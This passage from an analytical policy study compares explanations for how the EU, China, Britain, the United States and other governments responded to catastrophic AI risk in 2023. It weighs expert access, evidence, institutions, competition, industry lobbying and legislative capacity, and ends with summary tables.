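We could learn little from Canada about the years before 2023, however, because Bengio and Hinton only became prominent critics that spring. A minister who asked them about AI in 2019 would probably have heard about its promise, so having them nearby would not have helped the government see the danger.

Israel had no frontier AI developer, but its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had access to experts. He spoke in the United States with Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. *Benjamin Netanyahu fears AI could ‘cannibalize’ more jobs than it creates* (Daniel, 2023) reports that he talked mostly about jobs and monopolies. Later that week, he told the UN General Assembly that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". JTA, a Jewish news agency, notes that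 he spent the last six minutes of the speech on AI and repeated arguments from his conversation with Musk.

The expert-access explanation predicts this sequence, and hosting frontier AI companies cannot account for it. But the sequence does not prove that the three people Netanyahu met persuaded him. He may have sought them out because the subject already worried him. Two of them also ran AI companies, so the meetings were partly access to the industry. Contact with company heads did not produce the same result everywhere. Sam Altman met the leaders of Japan, France and South Korea between April and June, and none of those countries' UN speeches later that year named a catastrophe.

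The UAE is close to the reverse case. Its government supported a developer near the frontier, but the country had no comparable community of researchers worried about catastrophe. Its representative warned the Security Council against overly rigid rules and did not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. This also suggests that access to experts predicts concern better than hosting companies does, though one speech may not represent a government's views.

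France had plenty of experts too, but the best known was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed the fear of extinction. Access to experts may therefore make a government concerned only when those experts are concerned. Adding this condition makes the explanation more accurate but harder to test, because a government may choose advisers who already agree with it.

### How well expert access explains the responses

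Experts' access to officials best explains what official texts said. Researchers' recommendations reached the White House before the executive order, and the order's definition of dangerous models closely resembles one in a paper by outside experts. In London, safety researchers helped decide what the government tested. In Israel, too, experts were in contact with officials before an official warning. In all three cases, the advice arrived early enough to have had an effect. The explanation would fail without that timing, but the timing alone doesn't confirm it.

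Leaders did not need private access to AI experts to give a public warning. Von der Leyen quoted a one-sentence statement that anyone could read. Mozambique and Ecuador had no known contact with the leading safety researchers before July. By mid-2023, governments that had never met the experts could read their message in newspapers.

Access to expert warnings was not enough either. Every delegation in the July debate heard Zeng's warning, but several named no catastrophe in the speeches that followed. Most had presumably written their speeches beforehand, so the debate is only a limited test of whether access matters. Russia's representative referred to the briefing directly but drew the opposite conclusion. He said the briefers had shown that AI was at an early stage, with more unknowns than knowns, and that a proper scientific discussion would take years. This fits Peter Haas's warning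 that leaders can use expert advice to justify delay.

Access to government does not explain binding duties well. Britain gave experts worried about catastrophe the most access, putting them in charge of a public body, but it imposed no binding duties. The EU imposed the strongest duties, and although the Future of Life Institute had some influence there, elected negotiators were already revising a law. The US Congress passed no comprehensive law, though some of its fellows and witnesses worried about catastrophe.

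Haas expected experts' influence to last longer where they held official posts, but the record is mixed. Britain's institute outlasted the government that created it. In the United States, President Trump revoked the executive order even though Paul Christiano held a post at the safety institute. The EU's duties survived because they were in a statute.

Experts therefore seem to have influenced which dangers governments named and how they proposed to test for them, but had much less influence over whether companies had to comply. Access to worried experts predicts concern somewhat better than hosting frontier AI companies does, but few countries have one without the other. Most of the evidence comes from Israel and the UAE, and a clear record from Canada could overturn this conclusion.

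## How the other explanations fare across the cases

Contact with worried experts helps explain which dangers governments named in 2023, but not why companies faced fines in one place and signed pledges in another. The other five explanations each account for part of that difference, but none fits every case.

### Missing evidence

In all five cases, activity increased sharply within seven months of ChatGPT's release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft in April 2023. The White House called in company heads in May, the month Sam Altman testified to the Senate. In June Rishi Sunak redirected his taskforce to safety, and two days later the European Parliament adopted duties for foundation models. Agency mandates and rivalries between states change too slowly to explain alone why these actions came so close together. The EU fits this pattern less well than the others,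 because the Council had agreed on duties for general-purpose systems before it could have reacted to ChatGPT.

The explanation is worse at predicting what governments thought the evidence meant. Chinese leaders saw that their companies were behind, and the CAC wrote rules about content, which it had policed for years. US senators talked a lot about jobs and elections. Britain and the White House came closest to the prediction, since both arranged tests of what the models could do.

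Warnings from before ChatGPT offer another check. By 2015 Bill Gates had publicly joined Stephen Hawking in warning about AI, and was puzzled that other people were not more afraid. Ritchie and colleagues report that a House of Commons committee studied AI in 2016, worried about bias, and wanted more research before any regulation. They also report that two years later the Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and dismissed concern about them as out of proportion. The peers had therefore heard the argument and found it unconvincing, as one would expect of people waiting for something they could see. The Obama White House had reached a similar view in October 2016, when its report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. China's 2017 plan and the European Commission's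 2021 memorandum contain no such reasoning, so officials there may have rejected the argument or never considered it.

But the new evidence in 2023 showed that AI models were capable, not that they could cause a catastrophe. When somebody at an American cabinet meeting asked ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, it failed. Four months after ChatGPT's release, the British government still called rules for foundation models premature. It changed course after prominent scientists spoke out, though nobody had demonstrated catastrophic harm in the meantime.

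Besides receiving more evidence, governments seem to have lowered their standard of proof. Interconnected, a technology blog, suggested in mid-2023 that regulators regretted having gone along with the early internet and social media. This regret is well documented in Washington, where both Joe Biden and Senator Richard Blumenthal expressed it. The explanation is less convincing for China, where the CAC had already regulated recommendation algorithms.

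### Existing institutions

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the EU would probably be the first large jurisdiction to regulate AI comprehensively, partly because it had the power to impose penalties and had already set up AI policy bodies. Because this forecast was made without knowledge of ChatGPT, it supports this explanation better than any account written afterwards.

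China fits this explanation best. The CAC reused its registry, its labels and its content rules, and went from a first draft to rules in force in about four months. Chuck Schumer, by contrast, admitted that Congress was "starting from scratch", as Interconnected reported. But Singer and Sheehan write that the science ministry led Chinese AI policy from 2017 to early 2020, while the CAC played only a marginal part. If ChatGPT had appeared in 2018, the science ministry, which promoted research, might have written the first response, so the explanation depends on which agency happened to be dominant at the time.

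Existing institutions explain the legal force of the US response almost exactly. Biden's order required companies to provide information, and it relied on a law that lets presidents demand it. The EU's rules for particular uses of AI also stayed close to its product law. The institutional explanation fits the EU's duties for models with systemic risk less well, because those duties depend on a model's abilities and apply whatever the buyer uses it for.

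*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that different histories gave Europe and China largely incompatible institutions, and that their paths on AI will probably keep diverging. Such path dependence explains governments that carry on as before well, but it explains Britain less well, because Britain changed direction in under three months.

### Why Britain departed from its pattern

British ministers usually give a new problem to an existing regulator. In 2019 they proposed a new regulator for online harms, then gave the job to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The white paper of March 2023 also left AI to existing regulators, but by November the government had created a public body to test frontier models.

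No existing regulator was responsible for how companies developed such models, so the new body did not take over any other regulator's work. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee, called the white paper "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". The centre of government was also easy to redirect. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that weak coordinating bodies left British technology strategy dependent on "ministerial whim". It cites a count of 11 growth plans or economic strategies since 2010, under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. Because plans changed so often, a prime minister with a new interest and £100 million already set aside faced few obstacles.

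The departure was also smaller than it looks. Ritchie and colleagues note that the taskforce copied the operating model of Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce, so officials had a recent template. And ministers kept to the old pattern on law and gave neither the sector regulators nor the new institute any statutory powers over AI. An explanation based on British institutions therefore correctly predicts that the government would impose no duties, but it gets the choice of subject wrong.

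If ministerial interest caused the change, later ministers could reverse it. According to the New Statesman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had briefed Sunak on existential risk, described AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with a leading international role on AI safety but describes a sharp recent turn in its policy. The institute survived under a new name.

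### What a study of official texts adds

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tested the institutional explanation on the wording of policy. They collected official texts from the EU, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They left out the UK, and did not publish a full list of the documents or say how many they collected.

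Their software moved a window of 15 terms along each text and recorded which terms appeared together. It scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*, *y*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together. If two terms each appear in 10 percent of windows, they would appear together in 1 percent by chance. If they instead appear together in 4 percent, the score is log₂4 ÷ −log₂0.04 = 2 ÷ 4.64, or about 0.43.

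Guo and Zhang linked the terms into a network for each jurisdiction. They then looked for the terms with the most links, the terms with the best-connected neighbours, and the terms closest to "safety".

| Texts | Term with the most links | Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Closest to "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk | Conformity assessment, notified body | Health (0.52), security (0.32) |
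| United States | Risk | Education, employment, finance | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Generated content, labelling | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |

One explanation is that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. On this account, the three use the same words for different things, so even governments that want to coordinate find it hard. The case evidence on European product law and Chinese labels fits this explanation.

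The American result is much weaker than it looks in the table. A term that occurs once falls into 15 windows, and Guo and Zhang report 15 for both "robustness" and "reliability". Their finding that American officials treat safety as an engineering property therefore rests on a single mention of each word, within three terms of "safety". "Finance" appears only six times. The European link is much stronger, since "health" and "safety" share 715 windows.

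Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* a "super-node", and it does have more links than any other Chinese term. But their published scores imply that "safety" is linked to 14 of the other 49 terms in all three jurisdictions. The software also protected some links to "safety" and "AI" from removal, which probably raised the link counts of both terms.

The choice of American documents matters too. In them, "automated system" occurs 209 times, more often than "AI" by itself. The phrase is in the subtitle of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, so the sample may focus heavily on civil rights and obscure the executive order's requirements on weapons and self-replication.

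None of the terms in the published tables names extinction or loss of control. The closest is the EU's "systemic risk", which is linked to 12 other terms, compared with 18 for "high risk". Twelve links is a lot for a concept that fits poorly with the view of the EU as a certifier of finished products.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that texts may differ from practice and that their period is short. The short period is a serious problem for a causal claim, because documents from 2023 onwards cannot show that a way of thinking existed beforehand. Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), covers 2017 to 2024. In his coding, binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of Chinese references to regulatory approaches, and China's emphasis on it rose by half over the period. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites another statistical study of Chinese, EU and American policies,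 which also found that regulatory philosophies diverged. All three studies omit Britain, the hardest case for the institutional explanation.

### Fear of falling behind

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) attributes the growing differences between American, Chinese and European rules to strategic competition. Guo and Zhang reply that governments that regulate different things cannot be competing over a single asset. The reply fails, because two countries can race to build the same models while one regulates their safety and the other their output. In these cases, competition affected how strict the rules were more than their type.

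China shows this most clearly. In May 2023 a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, observed that some Americans thought restraining AI would be a strategic blunder, but that China's strict draft rules suggested its authorities disagreed. By July the CAC had dropped or softened much of that draft. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, from the Berlin research institute MERICS, explains that the CAC had rarely regulated a field with such intense geopolitical competition. The final rules exempted systems that did not serve the public, such as models for medical diagnosis or factories, where Beijing wanted rapid adoption.

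The fear could matter even if it was inaccurate. Singer and Sheehan write that American chip controls looked like a possibly existential threat to Chinese AI in late 2022, but their effect proved modest because companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls.

France, Germany and Italy also cited the global race when they opposed duties for foundation models. They won a code of practice and a delay to fines, but failed to stop the stricter tier for the most capable models. In Congress, talk of China came with a definite request for research money and a tentative one on testing. Chun and colleagues likewise find that rivalry strengthens the case for rules that favour faster innovation.

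American politicians and witnesses nevertheless spoke freely about catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic telling senators that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten "humanity as a whole". Fear of a rival can weaken duties without discouraging such talk, because a speech doesn't delay a model the way a compulsory test may while a competitor releases its own. The talk can even intensify the race, since anyone who expects AI to be that powerful has more reason to want their own country to build it first.

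Chinese rules left out catastrophe because the CAC's job is to regulate content. Competition explains why the text became milder after the April draft, but it does not explain this omission, because the CAC wrote that draft before it gave way to economic concerns, and the draft did not mention catastrophe either.

Competition explains the EU's response least well. The EU trailed both the United States and China in AI, yet it adopted the strictest duties of the four on catastrophic risk. Those duties were likely to burden American companies, but that does not reconcile the EU's response with the explanation, because the three member governments most worried about the race opposed the stricter tier of duties.

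### Industry resistance

Few companies in these cases opposed every rule. OpenAI asked for licences, IBM wanted rules for particular uses, and Baidu asked for changes to a regulation it expected to have to follow. This matters for the earlier neglect because a company that fights all rules is trying to keep the subject off the agenda. A company that asks for amendments accepts that the subject is on the agenda and tries to make the rules cheaper or easier to meet.

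There is much more evidence of the second approach in 2023. Chinese companies already had experience with it. Sheehan finds that scholars, journalists, mid-level officials and company researchers shaped China's early AI rules more than orders from Xi Jinping did. For example, Tencent's blander name for deepfakes had changed the wording of a regulation but not stopped it. American companies helped draft their own pledges, most of which, according to Interconnected, described things they already did. In Britain, developers agreed to testing but kept their model weights.

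Lobbying by large technology companies did not win them an exemption from the EU's rules. Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft reported spending about €22.5 million a year on EU lobbying across all subjects, not just AI, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. The duties for general-purpose models survived the negotiations, though without compulsory outside testers.

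California is a problem for the idea that governments impose the weakest duties where they depend most on AI companies. Most of the leading companies are there. Yet the state's AI law makes companies plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection, as Scott Singer explained in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). The California law came after 2023 and mainly requires planning and disclosure, which large developers can manage. It is therefore evidence against the view that companies can block rules, but is consistent with the view that they can keep them light.

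None of this shows what companies did before 2022. Hardly anyone in government had proposed requiring companies to address catastrophic risk, so companies had almost nothing to lobby against. Officials may have held back because they expected objections, but there are no drafts of unmade proposals to compare as a way of checking this.

### Legislative capacity

The EU and Congress were at very different stages when ChatGPT appeared. European negotiators could add articles to a bill that the Commission had published in April 2021. The bill's duties for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, 52 months after it was published. If Congress had started with Altman's hearing in May 2023 and worked at the same pace, any duties it imposed would have taken effect in September 2027. Congress can move faster, as the TikTok law showed, but only when both parties agree.

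Expertise mattered less than this head start. European negotiators legislated even though nobody could yet measure the capabilities they wanted to regulate.

China fits the prediction that ministries would act quickly without a contested vote. Its delay of a comprehensive AI law fits less well, because Singer and Sheehan link the delay to a wish to promote development rather than to difficulty in passing the law.

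A lack of votes does not explain why Britain didn't regulate frontier AI. Sunak's Conservative government had a majority and chose not to legislate. Labour then won a larger majority after promising binding rules for the most powerful models. In July 2024 the new government announced that it would "establish the appropriate legislation", but it did not introduce any.

### Timing, framing and legal force

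The final table separates three outcomes: timing (when a government acted), framing (which dangers it addressed and by what kind of measure) and legal force (how binding the result was). "Yes" means the outcome matches the explanation's prediction. This does not prove a cause, because several explanations can match the same outcome. A dash means the explanation gives no clear prediction for that case. The table leaves out rows where an explanation predicts nothing distinctive, and includes the earlier result on expert access for comparison.

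| Explanation | Outcome | EU | China | UK | US executive | US Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Timing | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Missing evidence | Framing | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Existing institutions | Framing | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Existing institutions | Legal force | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Fear of falling behind | Timing | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
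| Fear of falling behind | Framing | No | Yes | – | Partly | Partly |
| Fear of falling behind | Legal force | No | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
| Industry resistance | Legal force | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislative capacity | Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislative capacity | Legal force | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expert access | Framing | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
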